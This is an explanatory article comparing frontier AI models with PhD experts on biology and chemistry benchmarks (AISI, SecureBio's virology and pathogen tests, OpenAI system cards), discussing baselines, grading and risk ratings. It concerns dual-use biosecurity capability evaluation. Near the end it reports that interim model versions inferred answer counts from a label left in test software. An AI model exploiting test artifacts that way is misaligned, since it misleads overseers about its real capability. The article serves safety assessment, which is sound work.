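# Frontier AI models compared with PhD experts in biology and chemistry

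## The UK AI Security Institute's measurements, 2022 to 2025

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which take in text and often images and write a reply. Since 2023, governments, nonprofits and AI companies have given these models and scientists with PhDs the same biology and chemistry questions and compared their scores. Models from 2022 did clearly worse than the scientists. Between early 2024 and mid-2025, newer models overtook the scientists on most of the tests.

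Biology and chemistry get this attention because the same skills can be used for medicine or misuse. For example, a model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to a student working on a vaccine, but could also be useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Until recently, the shortage of trained specialists limited who could attempt risky work. Governments want to know whether a chatbot now gives advice as good as a specialist's, and the simplest way to find out is to give both the same test.

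The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The government published it on 18 December 2025. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government wants officials, companies and researchers to use the report as a shared evidence base.

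### What the comparisons measure

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists get on the same test as the model under stated conditions. Those conditions can change the score a lot. Specialists usually do better with a search engine and plenty of time than when working quickly from memory, so "better than experts" means little unless the reader knows what time and resources the experts had.

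Some test questions ask for facts or for the design of an experiment. A troubleshooting question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks for the cause or the next step. This is closer to what people need from a colleague in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples. Troubleshooting also draws on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, compares this to cooking, where owning a good recipe book does not make someone a top chef.

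A high score does not show whether a model helps anybody. Researchers call that help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Measuring it requires a trial with human participants, often novices with little or no laboratory experience. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a 2024 account of AISI's methods, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call such trials the gold standard but note that they are slow and expensive. AISI has run several with novices, but it cannot run one for every new model, so it uses question sets as a cheaper substitute.

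### How AISI builds its question sets

AISI keeps two private sets of open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the subject. The model has to write an answer instead of picking one from a list. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained this choice in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (September 2024): people who use a chatbot ask open questions, and a model that sees multiple-choice options can reach the right one by ruling out the others.

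The question writers try to stay close to what a real user would ask. Some questions resemble a novice's and contain a misconception that the model has to detect, while others resemble a specialist's and concern a niche topic. The writers avoid questions that a simple web search would answer. They usually test the questions on people or AI systems in two or three rounds, fixing any ambiguities they find, before finalizing them.

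Experts also write marking guidance for each question, defining what counts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. An automatic grader, an AI model that marks open-ended answers against this guidance, then does most of the marking. Under the example prompt that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen printed, the grader must accept synonyms, use nothing outside the guidance, and record refusals separately from wrong answers. The prompt presents every answer as a scientist's, so it does not reveal whether a person or a model wrote it.

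An AI grader might still mark another model's answers too generously or inaccurately. AISI therefore checks the grader again whenever it tests a model that is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. Human experts typically mark 50 of the new model's answers on each question set, and staff compare those marks with the grader's. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On finished question sets, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually saw values of 0.75 to 0.90, which means the grader and experts disagreed between a tenth and a quarter as much as they would have if marks were random.

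Bias in the grader matters more than this kind of noise when comparing models with experts. A grader that is strict only with people could show a gap where none exists, while being too strict with everybody would leave the gap roughly intact. AISI checks for this bias by comparing the share of answers that the grader and the human markers call correct, separately for human and model answers. As of September 2024, it had found no sign that graders favoured their own outputs.

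Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so AISI averages over several attempts, typically five in 2024, ten for most results in the Trends Report, and twenty for the tasks with images. It calculates the standard error from the standard deviation of scores across questions. Since each question's score lies between 0 and 1, that standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and with 280 questions the standard error of a model's average cannot exceed about three percentage points (0.5 divided by the square root of 280). Sampling noise in the model's score is therefore a small problem here, and uncertainty in the experts' score is a larger one.

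In the 2024 method, staff also tuned the prompts for each model separately, using questions kept out of the final test. They wanted to measure the best results a skilled user could get, a reasonable aim for a risk assessment. A casual user may get worse results than these scores.

### Level with the experts in May 2024

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. It gave five anonymised public models more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience. They could search the web and took up to an hour per question.

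On average, most of the models scored about as well as the experts. One was slightly weaker, and another gave partial answers more often than the experts did. Performance varied by task. One model beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for research ideas, but when AISI asked how to program laboratory robots, some models invented functions that did not exist.

The human baselines in this comparison came from so few experts that one careless or unusually good participant can shift a baseline noticeably. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on advanced chemistry and on automation. In advanced biology, eleven experts each answered part of the question set.

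The grader was also weaker at this stage, before AISI improved it. It marked wrong answers as correct less than 1% of the time, but it often disagreed with humans about partial credit. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.52 between the grader and humans and 0.8 between humans. The later alpha values of 0.75 to 0.90 are much higher, but part of the rise may come from the change of measure, since alpha can treat a small difference in marks as less of a disagreement than a large one.

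### The order in which models passed the experts

The Trends Report tracks such results over time, mostly as relative scores. A relative score is a model's score divided by the expert baseline, minus one, so 0 means the model matched the experts and +0.6 means it scored 60% above them.

In 2022, models scored -0.4 on the biology questions. A model first passed the experts in the first quarter of 2024, which fits the rough parity that AISI described that May. By 2025, the best models had reached +0.6. In chemistry, a model first passed the experts about half a year later than in biology, in the third quarter of 2024. The expert baselines were 38% for biology and 48% for chemistry.

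AISI reports separate results for the troubleshooting questions in the two sets. Experts scored 44% on them in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do so, the best by almost 90%. I would have expected troubleshooting to be harder for models than the other questions, because the usual account of tacit knowledge implies that it should be the last thing a text-trained system learns.

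In late 2024, AI models first produced feasible protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AISI confirmed in a wet lab that a selection of them worked. An expert needs several hours to write the kind of protocol AISI asks for, and a model needs seconds. AISI scores protocols on a 10-point rubric in which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. A protocol that scores under 5 lacks at least one essential component and would fail as written.

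The late-2024 date is when models passed a fixed threshold, and there is no published expert score for comparison. Pencharz and colleagues wrote at the time that an expert baseline would make the results easier to interpret. The Trends Report nevertheless lists protocol writing among the tasks on which models outperform PhD-level experts, and a summary chart includes a line labelled "expert baseline", but the detailed chart shows only rubric scores. Until AISI publishes experts' scores on the same rubric, it is safer to conclude only that models can write workable protocols and to treat the comparison with experts as unresolved.

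Grading is harder here too. In the 2024 method, the grader marked each protocol ten times and AISI took the median, then had two human experts check five of the "feasible" answers per task. In one case study, on the genetic modification of petunias, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked, mainly because the rubric required the answer to name a particular component and the grader accepted a generic description. The sample was small, and a lower score does not necessarily mean that a protocol is infeasible. Still, a grader that is lenient on one line of a rubric can change the date at which models seem to reach the threshold, and Pencharz and colleagues found that little of the work of tuning a grader for one task carries over to the next.

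**Questions with images, mid-2025.** In the second quarter of 2025, a model passed the experts on two of three tasks that combine images with text. This was the last type of question on which a model passed the experts. A novice might ask such a question by photographing a dish or an instrument reading and asking what has gone wrong. Expert baselines on the three tasks were 42%, 48% and 64%. Until shortly before then, models gave far worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have.

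### What the relative scores amount to

AISI's headline figures are easier to judge when converted to ordinary marks. A model's mark is the expert baseline multiplied by one plus its relative score. In biology, where the expert baseline is 38%, the relative scores of -0.4 in 2022 and 0.6 in 2025 convert to about 23% (0.38 × 0.6) and 61% (0.38 × 1.6). These are best read as shares of the available marks, since some answers may earn partial credit. The relative scores must be proportions, because if -0.4 meant 40 percentage points below the experts, the 2022 models would have scored -2%.

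By the same calculation, a troubleshooting score "almost 90% better" than a baseline of 44% is about 84%. This is more impressive than the biology result because it closes more of the gap between the experts' score and 100%, a difference that the relative scores partly hide. The best model on the biology set closed 23 points of a 62-point gap, while the best on biology troubleshooting closed about 40 of 56.

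A low baseline leaves more room for a large relative score. The most that any model can reach is one divided by the baseline, minus one:

| Test | Expert baseline | Highest possible relative score | Marks needed for +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | +1.63 | 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | +1.08 | 77% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | +1.27 | 70% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | +1.63 | 61% |
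| Image task A | 42% | +1.38 | 67% |
| Image task B | 48% | +1.08 | 77% |
| Image task C | 64% | +0.56 | out of reach |

The difference between the experts' scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, affects the comparison behind AISI's description of chemistry as "quickly catching up" with biology. A model that got 61% on both sets would have a relative score of +0.6 in biology but only +0.27 in chemistry. The difference also affects the crossing dates. If models' scores rose equally on both sets, they would pass 38% before 48%, so the half-year between the biology and chemistry crossings could come entirely from the experts' scores.

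Comparing raw marks does not show whether models are better at biology or chemistry either. The biologists may have scored lower than the chemists because their questions were harder, in which case 61% in biology is a better performance than 61% in chemistry. Or the chemists may have been a stronger group. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so I would not rely on any claim that models are better at one subject than the other. The evidence that models outperform experts within each subject is stronger.

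### How solid the baselines are

The largest uncertainty is who the experts were. AISI describes them as PhD holders or equivalent professionals, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about regulation and risk but have little recent laboratory practice, which would make them a sensible choice for some questions but a weak one for questions about laboratory technique. AISI has not published how many baseline participants came from policy, so outside readers cannot correct for their effect on the results.

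The way participants are paid can also distort the human baseline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a scheme that paid a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some participants typed a brief wrong answer and moved on. Since AISI designs its questions to be hard, this would lower the baseline where the comparison matters most.

AISI's remedies address the second problem better than the first. It works with people it has known for a long time, which it says helps "somewhat". Before large experiments, it asks colleagues how they would game the payment scheme, and then presumably fixes the flaws they find. It also tries to settle in advance, with the officials who will use the results, what kind of expert the model should have to beat and whether that expert may search the web. Statistical power calculations can set the number of participants.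 These are good practices, but the Trends Report does not state how far AISI applied each of them to the baselines of 38% and 48%, or how many experts each figure is based on.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is slightly inconsistent about the biology baseline. It puts the average score of biology PhD holders at 40 to 50%, then a few lines later gives the baseline as 38%. The range is probably a loose rounding of the two subjects' baselines. The headline relative score is sensitive to such differences. The same 61% would be a relative score of +0.35 against a baseline of 45%, and +0.22 against 50%.

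I doubt that underestimated expert scores explain all of the models' 2025 lead in biology. To erase it, the experts' true score would have to be 61% rather than 38%, which means that carelessness or poor selection lost them more than a third of the marks they should have earned. In biology troubleshooting, their true score would have to be 84% rather than 44%. The dates when models first overtook experts are much less certain. A model barely ahead of a 38% baseline would be behind a 45% one, so a modest correction could move the first biology crossing from early 2024 to some months later. The direction of the trend therefore looks reliable, but the exact dates and size of the lead do not.

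AISI's scores may also understate what the models can do, because it often lacks the means to fine-tune them (train them further on a particular task) and does not give them as much computing time as they could use. Written tests leave out the trial and error of laboratory work, which is why AISI warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the support that a PhD researcher gives in the lab.

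### No second edition yet

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish the Trends Report regularly, but its list of publications had no second edition as of late October 2026. Its 2026 capability updates mainly cover hacking, and its two chemistry and biology posts from October 2026 cover specialised biological models and coding agents that rebuild biological software. The public trend therefore stops with models released by October 2025.

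The nonprofit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on practical virology. In April 2026, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

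## The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the VCT to test whether a model can give a virologist the help that usually comes from an experienced colleague. The test consists of troubleshooting questions like those in AISI's sets. SecureBio has published more than AISI about who its experts were and the conditions they worked under, so outsiders can examine its expert baseline more closely.

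### How SecureBio made the test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and removed any that they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

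The test concentrates on virology methods that could serve both beneficial research and misuse. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Laboratories use the remaining methods every day, so a high score is evidence of troubleshooting skill and not of dangerous knowledge as such. SecureBio does not post the questions openly, which makes it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the questions.

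For the expert baseline, virologists answered only questions in specialties they had named as their own. They had not written or reviewed any of these questions (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 2025). They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

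Matching questions to specialties should raise the experts' score, but barring them from consulting colleagues should lower it. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that PhD students whose experiments failed would often ask several colleagues, some with decades of practice. The ban on AI models probably made little difference at the time, because when SecureBio asked some of the participants whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no.

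The experts' experience also varied widely. SecureBio required at least one year of graduate-level research, and participants averaged just under six years. Some participants may have been doctoral students, and a panel of senior virologists might have scored higher.

### Scores in April 2025

The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%.

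These averages are not directly comparable, because the models answered the whole test and each expert answered only part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared each model with each expert on only the questions that expert had answered. On those questions, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 81%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored 75%. AI Frontiers gives slightly different figures, with 57 virologists instead of 68 and o3 ahead of 95% of them, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

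Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. A model first passed the experts on AISI's biology questions in the same quarter. The Gemini result became known only later, because SecureBio finished the test after the model's release and then scored older models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived only in autumn 2024, so models did not need that technique to pass the median virologist.

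According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, all but one of the frontier models in the comparison scored above the expert average. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67% of the experts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o beat only 53%.

### How the marking exaggerates differences

In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the model or expert has to pick out all the true ones. One wrong judgement loses the whole question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the same rule, writes it as a formula:

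Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that every question has five statements, all of which must be judged correctly, and that the chance of judging one correctly does not depend on the others. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly then gets 22% of questions right (0.74 to the fifth power), and someone who judges 85% correctly gets 44%. Those are roughly the scores of the experts and o3, so a doubled score can reflect an 11-point difference in accuracy on individual statements. With ten statements per question, the same scores would require accuracies of about 86% and 92%, a difference of only six points.

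The rule also makes the experts' low score look worse than it is. Flipping a coin for each of five statements would give a score of 3%, so experts at 22% clearly know a good deal. They seldom judge all the statements in a question correctly.

Scores also depend on how errors are distributed across questions. A person who is right about 74% of statements could score as high as 74% if all the errors fell in the same 26% of questions. Part of the gap could therefore arise because experts spread their errors over many questions while models concentrate theirs in a few. That part would still reflect a real difference in how often each gives a completely correct answer, but it would be weaker evidence about who knows more virology.

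Changing the question format can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared two sets of results for o3 and its predecessor o1. When OpenAI asked for a single correct option, on an early version of the test with slightly different questions, both models scored 59%. When SecureBio asked for all the correct statements, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The experts took the harder select-all version, so their 22.1% is not comparable with a single-choice score of 59%. The select-all format is also harder for models than writing a free answer, as Ho and Berg point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

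### Why the experts scored so low

SecureBio had expected its virologists to score higher. It attributes their low scores to the answer key, which reflects the consensus of a few virologists. An individual virologist has worked with only some variants of a method and will sometimes disagree with that consensus. SecureBio suggests that models, having learned from papers, forums and patents across the field, reproduce the pooled opinion of many specialists, a case of "the wisdom of the crowd".

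Judging by the five-statement illustration, pooling could be enough to explain the gap. If three experts are each right on 74% of statements, make their errors independently and vote, the majority is right on 83% of statements and the group scores 40%. With five such experts, the figures rise to 89% and 54%. Real virologists share training and misconceptions, so their errors overlap and a real panel would gain less. Still, o3's score in 2025 was about what a small panel of average experts might achieve under favourable assumptions.

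Letting virologists work together would test the consensus explanation directly. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to study how a group of experts does on the VCT. SecureBio does not appear to have published the result. If a group scored far above 22%, that would support the consensus explanation, and the fair comparison for a model would be a research team instead of one person. If a group scored about the same, that would suggest a problem with the questions or the answer key.

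Other causes probably contribute to the gap. The trial with non-experts removed the easier questions by design, and the remaining ones often concern niche problems that one contributor happened to encounter. Half an hour is also a short time to solve a problem that took its author days in the laboratory. These causes are compatible with SecureBio's explanation, but they make it hard to estimate how much of the gap is due to consensus.

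The answer key may sometimes be wrong. During testing, SecureBio saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with it. Such answers count as errors even if the model is right, so a score measures agreement with expert consensus. That agreement is a good substitute for correctness only while the experts know more than the model. According to Ho and Berg, the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

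Donoughe, SecureBio's former AI director, has become more sceptical of expert judgement since the test appeared. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, he writes that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics. He also thinks they overestimate how hard it is to put their tacit knowledge into writing. If he is right, the models' success at troubleshooting is less surprising than the usual account of tacit knowledge suggests.

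### Later models

SecureBio has continued to test models before their release. It measured a VCT score of 52.0% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 (April 2026), the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model (June 2026), which also outscored every expert.

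The table sets these results beside the 2025 scores. Its last column converts each score into accuracy per statement under the five-statement illustration.

| Model or group | VCT score | Relative score | Experts beaten | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | 0 | – | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | +0.52 | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | +0.70 | 81% | 82% |
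| o3 | 43.8% | +0.98 | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | +1.35 | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | +1.44 | 100% | 88% |

SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's score, which is so narrow that it can only describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty of up to 2.8 points on a 322-question test, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of about two points might not hold on a new set. The models' roughly 30-point lead over the average expert is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

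Models also beat the experts on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). SecureBio modelled this text-only test on the VCT and keeps it private. The questions concern practical work with human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. The expert baseline is 31%, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%.

Refusals complicate comparisons on the HPCT, because a model gets no marks for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio also calculates scores on only the questions each model answered, and on these both models did better than GPT-5.5. But a model may refuse some kinds of question more than others, so these scores are based on different selections of questions.

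### Open-weight models and saturation

The results so far come mostly from models that companies keep on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 others on SecureBio's tests.

Reflection tested the models on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 revision of the VCT, which has 279 questions in total. Beam scored 52%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.1% on the same questions. It tied for third with DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind GLM-5.2 at 56.4% and Inkling 1T at 55.5%. The models had no web search or other tools, but SecureBio's experts could search the web.

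GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the original edition, which includes images, so its score is not equivalent to Beam's 52%. The HPCT allows a closer comparison because it has no images. Beam scored 61% on it, less than four points below what the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored seven months earlier, although SecureBio may have changed some questions in between.

All 13 open-weight models beat the HPCT's expert baseline of 31%. The lowest scored 48.3%, a relative score of +0.56. Expert-level answers to these questions are therefore no longer limited to a few closed models or the best open ones. This limits what pre-release tests of closed models can achieve, because companies can change the safeguards on models they host but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

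The top five models on the HPCT scored within one percentage point of each other: Beam at 61%, GLM-5.2 at 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max at 60%. The test has 100 questions, so a point is worth one question, and Beam's lead is too small to call it the best of the five. The test is saturated in the sense that leading models score alike, even though they still miss about 40% of the questions. It still distinguishes weaker open models from stronger ones.

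It is less clear why the leading models cluster at 60%. The remaining questions may be hard for all of them, in which case better models will score higher. Errors in the answer key may also limit how high anyone can score, and all-or-nothing marking magnifies their effect. If one statement in ten has a wrong or disputable answer, and those errors are independent, a flawless scientist would score only 59% on five-statement questions.

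The same arithmetic weakens an argument that Ho and Berg made about the VCT in June 2025. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the best score was then only 43.8%, and they found it implausible that half the questions could be faulty after such careful review. They were right that outscoring experts is not saturation, and later models did score higher. But if each question has five statements, errors in about 13% of the statements would make half the questions faulty. That error rate is still high for reviewed material, but much less implausible than 50%.

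Checking the questions that all the leading models miss would help separate the two explanations. If the models choose the same "wrong" statements, reviewers should recheck the answer key. Eventually, though, the reviewers may be less accurate than the models they are checking. Donoughe proposes having models predict the results of original experiments, so that nobody has to know the answer in advance. He acknowledges that this does not work for new theories or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

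## Company system cards and other tests against experts

AI companies run tests like SecureBio's on their own models and publish the results in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that comes with a new model. OpenAI has used the same four troubleshooting tests in many of its cards and gives an expert score for each. It uses those scores to help decide how strong a model's safeguards must be, so it matters which experts it picked and which of their scores it used.

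### OpenAI's four tests

All four tests concern practical laboratory skill, which OpenAI believes is one of the main things novices lack. The virology test is SecureBio's VCT, in the select-all format.

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test by FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science. OpenAI turned 108 of the test's questions into short-answer questions. Each question gives a well-known published protocol with a serious error added, describes the result, and asks how to fix the procedure.

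OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it. It has 60 questions with four options each. Some answers should be known only to people who have tried the procedure. An outsider could find other answers only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. They had to change several steps in any published protocol so that neither a model nor a person could look it up. They wrote three questions per protocol, each with a realistic mistake and the failed outcome.

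The table gives OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra. In the last column, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what the model can do.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Expert bar | GPT-6 Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
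| Tacit knowledge | 60 | number not given | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

By OpenAI's count, GPT-6 Astra passes three expert thresholds but misses the one for ProtocolQA. It passes TroubleshootingBench, even though that test uses private protocols and ProtocolQA uses public ones. The ProtocolQA threshold is almost 18 points higher than the TroubleshootingBench threshold, while the model's scores on the two tests are only seven points apart. If the thresholds were swapped, GPT-6 Astra would pass ProtocolQA and, before any adjustment for refusals, fail TroubleshootingBench. The scientists did much better on published protocols, perhaps because many of them had used similar ones, whereas a private protocol is familiar mainly to its author.

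### How the choice of bar decides the verdict

In OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1, every model beat the median expert's score of 57% on the tacit-knowledge test, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

A consensus score takes the most common expert answer to each question as the group's answer. Suppose five experts each have a 57% chance of being right on any question, err independently, and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other three options. Their most common answer would then be right 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. Combining the answers of about five ordinary experts could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between 57% and 80%, though it would probably take more than five because real experts' errors overlap. A model that scores below 80% may still be better than most of the individual experts in the group.

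The bars at the 80th percentile are also harder to beat than an average. On the VCT, GPT-6 Astra beats both, but its relative score is +1.52 against the virologists' mean of 22.1% and about half that, +0.80, against OpenAI's bar of 31%.

These percentiles come from small groups. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so one unusually strong or weak recruit could noticeably change the TroubleshootingBench threshold. GPT-6 Astra passed by 12 points, which is probably enough that such a change wouldn't reverse the result, but a narrower pass would be weak evidence.

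OpenAI also defines the 54% ProtocolQA bar inconsistently. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes it as a "consensus expert baseline", while the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes it as the 80th percentile. About four of the 19 scientists reached 54% if it is the 80th percentile, and possibly none did if it is a consensus score. Under either definition, GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% could be above the typical participant's score. The ProtocolQA result is therefore good evidence that models have not overtaken the best scientists at this task, but poor evidence that an average PhD scientist would beat them.

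### The tacit-knowledge test from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

The tacit-knowledge test has had the same consensus baseline since the o1 card, so it is the easiest of the four tests to track over time.

| Model (date of card) | Score as answered | Refusals counted as correct | Against the 80% consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | above 57%, not above 80% | – | not above |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 65% | 83.8% | depends on refusals |
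| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | below 80% | above 84.1% | depends on refusals |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 81.7% | – | above |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | – | 84.1% | above, with refusals counted |
| GPT-6 Astra (later in 2026) | 63.3% | 90.0% | depends on refusals |

The "as answered" column shows hardly any progress because newer models refuse more questions. GPT-6 Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, which implies that it declined 16. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. That is a fairer estimate than either published figure if the declined questions were about as hard as the others, but it is too high if they were harder. The same calculation puts GPT-5.4 Thinking at about 80%, level with the consensus.

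SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores leave out refused questions, so they are lower than OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores. The GPT-6 Astra card includes both. On the VCT, SecureBio's figure is 57.8% and OpenAI's is 63.1%, for slightly different versions of the model. If the two series were combined, most of the apparent change in capability would come from how the scores are calculated.

The test is also short, with each question worth 1.7 points, so GPT-5.5 Pro beat the consensus by one question. OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated and may retire it. It suspects the same of TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, slightly less than GPT-5.5.

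VCT scores are harder to compare over time than tacit-knowledge scores. OpenAI moved from a single-choice version to the harder select-all format, and it reported 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card but 322 in the GPT-6 Astra card. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.5% and GPT-6 Astra's 55.8% would be too close to rank even if the question counts matched.

The newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that it did slightly worse on this group of biology tests than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that it scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, at roughly 61%, but lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same on the VCT. Leading models' scores have more or less levelled off, far above the average expert's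 on the VCT but still short of perfect.

### What the companies did with the scores

OpenAI rates models against two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI must add safeguards before it releases a model rated High.

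In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High as a precaution. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the real world. The following month, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating. GPT-5.6 was the first family whose smaller, faster models were also High. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are High too.

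A precautionary rating is a reasonable use of these tests. They cannot show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, but that success is hard to rule out when a model scores above most experts on three of them. OpenAI writes of the rating that further wet-lab trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". Models that missed the ProtocolQA threshold still received the rating.

Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having determined that the model needed them. Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This is a weaker finding than a High rating because Google sets the early-warning level below the threshold it wants to guard.

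To test whether GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory data. It set the bars for the new tasks with the help of a survey that asked 14 outside experts what score would be worrying. These bars are not scores achieved by humans, so falling short of one does not mean that a model did worse than a human.

GPT-6 Astra missed all four. In one task, it predicted how single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Its predictions explained 40% of the variation in the results, against a bar of 60%. In an older task, on variants of a virus used in gene therapy, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the measurements. The bar was 0.60, and a simple baseline using a freely available protein model reached 0.29.

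Thresholds based on opinion can change. One task that OpenAI has since retired gave the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50% in April 2026 but used 30% in July, and no model came near either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, although picking one candidate at random would give 20%. The models were not told that only one answer was right, so the low scores may partly reflect how many candidates they chose. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had inferred the number of correct answers from a label left in the test's software.

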